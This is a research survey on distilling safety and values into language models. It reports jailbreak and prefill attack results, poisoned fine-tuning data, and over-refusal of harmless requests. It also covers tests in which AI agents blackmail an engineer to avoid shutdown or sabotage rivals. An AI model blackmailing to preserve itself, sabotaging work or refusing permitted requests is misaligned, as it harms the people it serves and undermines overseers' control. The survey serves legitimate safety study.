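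In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own replies and used the reverse divergence. On a safety task built from datasets of hateful and offensive posts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% without a prompt and 75.3% with one. The original form of context distillation raised its score to 77.2%, and the on-policy form raised it to 79.6%. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the two forms scored about the same, at 83.3% and 83.1%, compared with 69.5% for the prompted model. The students beat their prompted teachers, which can happen because the loss compares probabilities while the test counts correct answers. But the test measured how well the models classified text, not whether they refused requests, and the models had already been through post-training.

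For politeness and lower toxicity, the 2021 experiment comes close to a direct counterexample to the idea that some ancestor of an aligned model must have had RLHF. Neither the teacher nor the student had any preference training, and the paper appeared a year before ChatGPT, so the pretraining text can't have included ChatGPT's replies. Human judgement entered through 14 conversations that two people wrote.

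By the KL identity, context distillation trains a student only to match the prompted base model, and Askell and colleagues described their prompt's effect as modest relative to the overall goal of alignment. Their models still made things up in conversation, and the researchers worried that a prompt might produce only a facade of honesty, for instance an assistant that implies it can book a flight. A developer could try to improve on this by filtering the prompted model's replies, using a pretrained model as the judge, as Anthropic later did for harmlessness, and repeating the process. How far that would get without preference training at any stage is still an open question.

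## Whether style, accuracy and refusals carry over

A student model that matches its teacher on the training prompts also has to answer prompts it wasn't trained on. On those, experiments have given very different results for tone, factual accuracy and refusals.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release, developers were training open models on its replies and reporting that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by making their own copies. They used SFT to train base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted publicly, including about 50,000 conversations from the site ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts and rated roughly 70% of the copies' replies as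 equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with known answers, the copies did much worse. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions, a test of facts that appear on Wikipedia. LLaMA 13B scored 20% before it was trained on the ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards. Its scores for coding and general knowledge didn't improve either, and adding more conversations didn't help. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions raised its score on that test to 27%.

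The copies learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. That is almost as often as two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt agree on using a list, which is 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's replies and 98% of the copy's. One published example is a question about how one learning algorithm improves on another. Like ChatGPT's answer, the copy's has an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content is completely wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

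The fall from 20% to 15% may overstate the damage. The test requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to answer in paragraphs can lose points for its wording. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests. The 6,000 examples used in targeted training could not have contained most of the answers, so the gain probably came from better use of facts the base model already had. The finding that broad imitation added no knowledge is more secure. It is also to be expected, because every training reply shows the teacher's style, but any one fact may appear only once or not at all.

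On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to lead to offensive text, the copies did become clearly less toxic as their training data grew, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT to do this, but the copies learned it from ordinary conversations, without any preference data of their own. The test covers only ordinary conduct, since nobody was trying to get round the copies' refusals.

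### What stronger base models changed

Gudibande and colleagues found that moving to a larger base model raised scores much more than extra imitation data did, and concluded that developers should build better base models instead of collecting more of that data. They also expected that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another group's persona and behaviour.

Base models have improved a great deal since the 2023 study, and developers now often distil a teacher's written reasoning instead of just its finished answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, a student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is about as small as the smallest model in that study. It solved 84.5% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*,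 models trained to reason scored 70.8% on the same problems, against 49.8% for their instruction-tuned counterparts.

The 2023 conclusion about accuracy therefore no longer holds for skills such as mathematics. Worked solutions show each step, and a base model already trained on a lot of mathematics can learn from them how to combine the steps. The conclusion probably still holds for recalling facts, such as details about a minor poet, because there are no steps to copy.

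The same small student complied with 88% of the plainly harmful requests in the HarmBench test. A student can therefore learn much of its teacher's skill without learning to refuse reliably.

### Copying refusals

If training on mathematics doesn't teach a student to refuse, training it on refusals might. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data, with GPT-4o as the judge. On this test, 3.1% of attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded.

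| Student | Before | After copying all replies | After copying only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma got 16.6 points worse after training on a safer teacher's outputs. Repeated runs confirmed that Gemma and Qwen got worse, but Llama's decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

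The last column suggests part of the cause. Another language model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning harmless but still discussing the dangerous subject. A borderline reply might explain a controversial piece of history or steer a role-play away from harmful content. o1-mini can keep such a discussion within safe limits, but a student trained only on the text may just learn to engage with these prompts. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the simple refusals alone, two students became safer than before training, but Gemma was still 7 points worse. Leaving out the other replies also cut the training data by about two-fifths, so some of the improvement could have come from less training.

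They suggest two further causes. One is that students magnify their teacher's mistakes. If o1-mini failed on the training prompts as often as it did on the test, the students were trained on nearly 900 harmful replies as if they were correct. Some support comes from research on neural networks in general, where *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. The other possible cause is forgetting, where training on a narrow task overwrites earlier abilities. All three students lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, and removing the borderline replies didn't bring those points back.

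Forgetting matters here because all three students had already been through their developers' safety training. Gemma's attack success rate was within two points of that of its teacher, o1-mini, so it had much more room to get worse than to improve. The experiment is evidence that training on a teacher's refusals can damage the ones a student already has, but it doesn't show how well such training works on a student that has none.

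### Copying the reasoning behind a refusal

A student might do better if it could see why the teacher refused. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, puts the reasons into the demonstrations:

1. Developers sort prompts into categories such as self-harm or privacy, and write a safety policy for each.
2. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and then a reply.
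3. A reward model removes examples with poor replies.
4. The developers delete the policy from each example and train the student with SFT on the reasoning and the reply.
5. Often they finish with reinforcement learning.

The training examples leave out the policy, so the student has to learn to recall the relevant rule and apply it unprompted. This resembles context distillation, except that the student also learns to write out the reasoning. In the original version, the teacher and student were the same model.

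Other developers have used the method to pass safety from one model to another. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested how well this works, using seven reasoning teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six instruction-tuned students (0.5 to 14 billion). Training on the teachers' reasoning made the students harder to attack. In one attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to try to get one through. Its success rate against a small Llama student fell from 88% before the training to 68% after it. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the rate fell from 68% to 18%.

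But a larger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student, even though larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies on the training prompts. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap. Copying the smallest teacher's reasoning also cut the 14-billion-parameter student's general ability by about half.

The students' failures were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced a harmful reply turned out to get a safe one more than half the time. They suspected that the harmful replies were left over from the student's original model. To test this, they fed each prompt and reply to both the trained student and its original version, and compared the lists of numbers, $h$, that the two networks computed at the last token:

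$$s(x,y)=\frac{h_{\text{student}}(x,y)\cdot h_{\text{original}}(x,y)}{\lVert h_{\text{student}}(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert h_{\text{original}}(x,y)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means training has hardly changed how the network represents that reply. Harmful replies tended to have higher values than safe ones. Picking the reply with the lowest value out of eight cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three tests, compared with taking a single sample. After reinforcement learning, the same rule still cut it by 22% to 48%, so traces of the original model remained after that stage too. A simpler rule, which picked the reply where the two models' token probabilities differed most, worked after SFT but raised the attack success rate on two of the three tests after reinforcement learning.

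The selection rule also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about a tenth, so the measure isn't specific to safety. One model, Llama Guard, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final replies, so anything it consistently misses would not show up in these results. Even so, the finding fits what the SFT loss allows, since a student can keep a small share of its old replies with little increase in loss.

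### Safety lost while copying something else

Most distillation aims at skill, and its examples have nothing to do with safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* shows what can happen to conduct in that case. These are average rates for models trained to reason in three ways and for their instruction-tuned counterparts:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
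|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped replies under a general push towards bias | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The distilled models scored close to their counterparts on toxicity and better on privacy. When the prompt contained examples of declining to reveal personal data, they leaked it in 5% of cases, against 22% for the instruction-tuned models and 83% for the SFT models. But they produced more stereotypes and refused a third of the harmless ethics questions. Reinforcement learning with rewards for good reasoning did worst of the three on stereotypes, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't preserve good conduct if the reward doesn't measure it.

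The gap between the SFT and distillation columns is harder to interpret because this kind of distillation is itself SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, so the columns differ more in models and datasets than in method. The paper suggests that behavior gets worse as a model drifts further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. On most prompts, the SFT models had drifted furthest and behaved worst. But on the toxicity prompts, the distilled model had drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Distilled models were still less toxic on average, so the direction of drift evidently matters more than the distance.

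The layout of the training examples can affect how much safety survives. Chat models use special tokens, called a chat template, to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small instruction-tuned models on 15,000 harmless instructions, using both the reference answers and the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. They trained each model once with the template and once with plain text, then tested every resulting model with the template.

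Gemma's attack success rate on one test rose from 16% to 19% with plain text and to 51% with the template. Qwen's rate on another test stayed at about 18% with plain text and reached 31% with the template. Llama became much less safe either way, with its rate rising from 12% to 30% with plain text and to 40% with the template. The template also made the students noticeably better at following instructions, so a developer who avoids it loses some of the benefit of distillation.

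Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's use of the template, but their own figures suggest that it comes from the teacher and student both using it. Gemma's rate was 18% when only the student used the template, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. Ordinary SFT on the reference answers, which involves no teacher, did about as much damage as distillation when it used the template, raising Gemma's rate to 53% and Qwen's to 32%. For those two models, the loss of safety seems to come from training on helpful answers in the format of a real conversation, whoever wrote them.

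### Safety in the first few tokens

Why should harmless examples weaken refusals at all? One candidate explanation is shallow safety, which Qi and colleagues described in 2024. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If $o$ stands for the opening of a reply, the chance of a harmful reply to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$$

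Suppose that before safety training, a model opens by agreeing to help 80% of the time, 90% of those replies turn out harmful, and replies that open with a refusal are never harmful. Then 72% of all replies are harmful. If training cuts agreeing openings to 1% and changes nothing else, that share falls to 0.9%, and the model looks very safe. But replies that open with agreement are still harmful 90% of the time, so an attacker who gets the model to start by agreeing will usually get a harmful reply.

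The same arithmetic would explain the effect of harmless training data. In a set of ordinary instructions, nearly every reply starts by complying with the request. If training on these replies also raises the share of harmful prompts where the model starts by complying from 1% to 20%, the share of harmful replies rises from 0.9% to 18%, even though none of the training examples is harmful. It would also explain why refusals are easy to copy, since the student has to change its behaviour at only a few positions.

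Fu and colleagues found the expected pattern in a small Qwen model. They took the model's replies to 500 harmful requests and compared its next-token probabilities with and without instructions to be safe. The difference was greatest within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was especially large at words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". They argue that SFT wastes effort because its loss counts every token of a long refusal equally. This is only partly right, because the loss has the strongest effect on tokens with low probability under the model, which include the opening of a refusal when the model tends to comply.

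Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *EOPSA*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model only on tokens where a safety-minded version of the model would turn towards checking for risk, for instance by writing "check" where the model itself would write "make". Training on these tokens, of which there was less than one for every two training replies, raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 54% to 89%.

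Some findings don't fit the shallow account. Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction in their students' internal state that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Gemma and Qwen, training with the chat template shifted this direction substantially, to a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, while training on plain text barely moved it. So the template training changed how these models represented harmful requests as well as how they began their replies. Deliberative alignment is also meant to change more than how replies begin, by making the student reason before it answers.

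### Correcting the student's own replies

If safety depends on a few decisions early in a reply, it makes sense to correct the student at those points, which on-policy distillation can do. In OPSA, a method from Fu and colleagues, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra instructions in its prompt. These encourage it to refuse when the request is harmful and to help when it is harmless. OPSA is thus an on-policy form of context distillation.

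The method works only if the instructions make the teacher safer than the student. To choose effective instructions, the team wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each turned a harmful reply from the untrained model into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three candidates, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher rate led to a safer student.

They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on prompts from the same dataset. One used replies by a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. The other, known as ThinkSafe, used replies that the student itself had written under instructions to refuse. Averaged over five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the results were:

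| Training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1% | 68 |
| SFT on the larger model's replies | 41% | 2% | 64 |
| SFT on the student's own replies (ThinkSafe) | 17% | 10% | 65 |
| OPSA | 12% | 7% | 68 |

OPSA did best on harmful replies and kept nearly all of the reasoning ability. But most of the improvement had already appeared once the team replaced the larger model's replies with the student's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, copying the larger model raised the share of harmful replies from 27% to 34%, much as copying o1-mini had hurt Zhang and colleagues' student models. The comparison somewhat favors ThinkSafe, because Llama Guard both selected its training replies and judged the results.

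A model may be able to copy another model's refusals. Liu and colleagues ran a wider comparison on three reasoning models. It included training on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 carefully filtered examples from an external model, and reinforcement learning with a safety reward. EOPSA is their refinement of on-policy distillation.

| Training | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
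|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 1% | 68.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 9% | 22% | 65.4 |
| ThinkSafe | 19% | 3% | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 10% | 65.9 |
| OPSA | 7% | 10% | 66.4 |
| EOPSA | 5% | 9% | 67.6 |

These figures are also averages, and the tests differ from those of Fu and colleagues, so only comparisons within each table are safe. SFT on a thousand good examples prevented more harmful replies than reinforcement learning did, but the students refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. One of them, the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, refused 29%. The advantage of on-policy training is more in teaching the student which requests to refuse than in teaching it to refuse, though even OPSA refused one harmless request in ten.

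The STAR-1 row matters most to whether RLHF is necessary, because it shows that a student can learn to refuse most harmful requests through plain SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning of its own. But all the students in both comparisons had been through post-training, and each refused some harmful requests before the safety training began. The on-policy methods rely on this existing tendency to refuse, because their teacher is the same model with a better prompt.

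Liu and colleagues also measured a limit of on-policy correction. They had the untrained student begin a reply to a harmful request, handed it to the teacher after a set number of tokens, and counted how often the teacher finished it safely. The teacher succeeded less often when the student had written more. A teacher that can't finish a reply safely gives poor guidance on its later tokens, so EOPSA stops the student's replies after 128 tokens at first and allows longer ones once the teacher can safely finish at least 75% of them. Without token selection, this schedule gave 86% safe responses in the smallest model, a modest gain over the 83% with a 1,024-token limit throughout.

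Resistance to determined attackers improved unevenly. OPSA beat ThinkSafe on all five models against attacks that supply the opening words of the reply, and it reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero on two models, as expected from a method that works on early tokens. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when a second model rewrote the request after each refusal.

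A low average success rate can also hide how often a persistent attacker would succeed. After OPSA, human-written disguises worked against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model only 0.7% of the time, but an attacker who tried all of them would get an answer to 62% of the 159 harmful requests. OPSA still did better than ThinkSafe, for which the figure was 91%.

### Restoring refusals that fine-tuning removed

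Distillation can also repair a compromised model. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who teaches a model a useful skill, such as writing database queries, using data that contains planted harmful examples. The model learns the skill but also answers dangerous requests. Their method, ROPD, then trains it with two teachers. The student matches the token probabilities of the original, safe model on harmful prompts and those of the compromised model on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps the skill. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm trains on a fixed set of texts rather than the student's own replies, so its success is not evidence for on-policy training.

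In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, planted examples had raised the attack success rate to 62%. ROPD cut it to 2.4% and left the model slightly better at database queries than before the repair. A rival method, SFT with extra weight on certain tokens, cut the rate to 6.3%, but the model lost about two-fifths of its skill. About 1,500 training examples were enough for ROPD.

The repair looked less complete when the team changed the format of the prompt. These are the attack success rates for the original model and the repaired one:

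| Format of the test prompt | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own chat template | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Minimal text | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| The attacker's template | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Guo and colleagues treat the rise to 19.7% as a limit on all such repairs, since every method they tried became less safe when the format changed. For ROPD, the repaired model is within about one point of its teacher in every format, including the one where the teacher is weak, which suggests that it copied the weakness from the teacher. This was an easy case, because the student had started as a copy of that teacher and had only recently diverged from it. But it shows how closely refusals can be copied when the teacher's probabilities are available and the two models share an origin. A developer who wants a student without the teacher's gaps therefore has to find and close them some other way.

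## Whether values carry over, and what reasons add

A student model can copy refusals because its training data contains refusals. Values are harder to copy because no dataset covers every situation where a value should affect behavior. Two models that agree on every training prompt may still act differently in a new situation.

### Opinions on contested questions

Opinions are the easiest part of a model's values to measure, since anyone can read them in its replies. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, from the PRISM dataset. At regular intervals during training, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's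 value on a topic $T$ is the average of those estimates:

$$v_s(T)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_{ij}(s)$$

Here $p_{ij}(s)$ is the estimated probability that the $i$-th answer to the $j$-th of the topic's 50 questions takes stance $s$. There are three stances, so a "value" is three probabilities that add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

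The models went through SFT on one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca of machine-written tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca replies were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. GPT-3.5 tends not to take sides, perhaps because of its own preference training, and the Llama model picked this up from ordinary conversations.

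Preference training on two common datasets then changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is a little too strong. In one of their comparisons, support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with a variant of DPO. The changes were usually small because the preferred and rejected replies took nearly the same stance and differed in length or tone. To test this, the team had another model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supporting reply was preferred, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing reply was preferred. PPO hardly moved it in either case, though it did more with a weaker KL penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions, but the paired replies in commonly used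 datasets usually differ too little in stance to change them much.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar result for two Gemini models. Versions that had been through SFT but no later stage scored much like the finished models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a test that tempts the model to cheat. The researchers don't claim this holds for other developers' models.

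WildChat and Alpaca both contain questions like those in the test, so the students were mostly repeating opinions they had seen. A second experiment comes closer to testing an unfamiliar situation. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' replies to the same 10,000 ordinary prompts, then put each student in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone. How often it did so roughly followed how often its teacher did. A habit of doubting that the year is really 2026 also followed the teacher, but expressions of distress after repeated criticism did not.

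Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to 540 prompts involving role-play were enough on their own to produce the blackmail, and replacing only those replies with another teacher's removed it. Google DeepMind concludes that the student had inherited a readiness to role-play. If so, the student had copied a habit of treating dilemmas as drama rather than a willingness to harm people, though the habit still led to blackmail.

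### When correct examples were not enough

Anthropic found this problem in its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The model in this scenario acts as an agent, which means it reads email and uses software on its own instead of answering a user. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

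They first asked where the behaviour came from, and concluded that training had left a gap rather than rewarded the behaviour by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use. This made the model behave well in chats but wasn't enough when it acted as an agent. There it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

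The team tried to fix this by training on demonstrations of the right choice. Claude generated scenarios in which an agent could, for example, sabotage a rival system to reach its goal, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not. Although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests, SFT on them cut misaligned acts only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was also poor at evaluating how an agent should behave.

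Next, the team added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote its replies, then deleted those instructions before training, as in context distillation. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, object to unjust rules and leave the final decision to people. The agent's choices stayed the same, but its replies contained more ethical reasoning. In one reply, the agent notes that altering performance data would falsify records, says that the measure is unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. Training on such replies reduced misaligned acts to about 3%.

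In the most efficient dataset, the user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude doesn't name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and says that operations staff and perhaps regulators should take part in the decision.

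| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice is much less like the test, so good results from training on it are better evidence that the model learned something general. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit. Good results from training on scenarios like the test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

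Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it, and that doing both works best. Their results are consistent with this but don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. Deleting the instructions changed what the replies said about honesty and deference as well as how much they explained. For the advice data, the most important step was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each reply to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, misaligned acts rose from 1% to 19%. But a rewrite can improve the advice and its tone as well as its reasoning. A cleaner experiment would delete only the explanations and keep the advice word for word.

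### Articles and stories instead of dialogues

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), developers train a model on machine-written texts such as articles and stories, usually between pretraining and SFT, a stage also called midtraining. A dialogue can show only what an assistant says, while an article can describe its character and a story can narrate what it thinks before it acts. Anthropic's documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with fiction about AI systems that follow it.

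The documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas training it on chats full of facts it doesn't know may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Schulman and Goldberg had warned of the same effect.

With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character set limits or dealt with self-criticism. The team doesn't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would be enough.

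Stories can teach bad conduct as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Although the characters were all human, the trained assistant did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, and never with polite users. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

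Anthropic's gains from SDF also lasted through further training. The team trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning on harmful requests. The versions already trained on the constitution documents scored better at the start and stayed ahead. But Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". If the rewards encourage cheating, they don't expect documents or advice to stop the model from learning to cheat.

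This was partly self-distillation, because Claude wrote nearly all of the training text. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and rewrote the advice it was then trained on. It had misbehaved in 22% of tests, but when given the relevant part of the constitution, it wrote examples that cut its rate to 1% after training. The student therefore behaved better than its teacher did without the constitution. But the teacher had already been through RLHF, so the result doesn't refute the claim that an aligned model needs RLHF somewhere in its ancestry. The first batch of stories is a partial exception, because a base model, which had not been through RLHF, wrote them from the constitution. They also reduced misaligned acts, though by less than the larger mixture did.

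### Identical examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used SDF to separate what a model does from why it does it. They wrote two descriptions of an AI with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One description explained these by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each description, then gave both copies identical SFT on cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other came to take more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

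An idealised learner would behave in the same way. For two possible motives $A$ and $B$ and demonstrations $D$, the rule for updating beliefs is

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the cheese examples fit both motives equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the outcome depends entirely on the learner's prior. SFT doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the rule explains why a student can match its teacher on every example and still acquire a different value.

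Li and colleagues also found that the method worked on a more serious problem, misaligned acts in scenarios like Anthropic's. Using a description of how an AI should regard its own replacement, they cut the rate of such acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. SFT on replies with written-out reasoning, the first stage of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more demonstrations, SFT with reasoning caught up on the second model, but both rates were then too close to zero to compare the methods. On this evidence, the main benefit of the documents is that a developer needs 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations.

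Li's team also tested the effect of reasons more directly than Anthropic had. They wrote three descriptions with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the bare rules. Explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, that failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. Reasons therefore helped, although some of their benefit may come simply from giving the model more guidance.

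### How easily the lesson comes undone

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of the method. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then used SFT on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the AI chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter lowered that rate to 13%.

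This result is unsurprising under the updating rule. Odds of 90 to 10 in favour of the charter are 9 to 1. If each conflicting example is twice as likely under the profit motive, four of them are enough to reverse the odds, and 164 should make the profit motive nearly certain. An ideal learner would have shifted even further than this one did. The result is worrying because developers train models on very large datasets, mostly chosen to teach skills, and could easily overlook a small share of examples that reward the wrong motive.

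Rules without demonstrations also carried over weakly. In another run, the SFT examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter and 19% of the time without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents only described the two clauses and gave no worked examples of them. The type of later training also mattered. For another Gemma model, training on documents about the charter raised adherence by 34 percentage points when SFT followed, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning did. Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented setting, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

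*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 paper from OpenAI, found that the effect could fade almost entirely. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems, and another on their documents about badly behaved ones. Both copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In realistic chats they differed only slightly and inconsistently, and in tests as agents they didn't differ overall. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better.

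Anthropic's gains lasted, while OpenAI's mostly didn't. Anthropic's documents explained a whole character, whereas OpenAI's described single choices. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. A plausible reading is that a disposition learned from documents survives when later training also rewards it, and fades or gives way when later training ignores or contradicts it.

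### Giving one model another's character

In Anthropic's work, the student learned mostly from text by its own model family, whereas Google DeepMind used a larger model to teach a smaller one. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered users' dilemmas according to a list of desirable traits, and Gemini 3 Flash trained on the answers without seeing the list. The researchers tested Flash in situations unlike the training data. In one, it acted as a therapist while another model played a client who pressed it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditor tried for five turns to make it violate a trait. Supervised finetuning on the answers improved Flash's conduct on all the alignment tests, and adding synthetic document finetuning improved it further on most.

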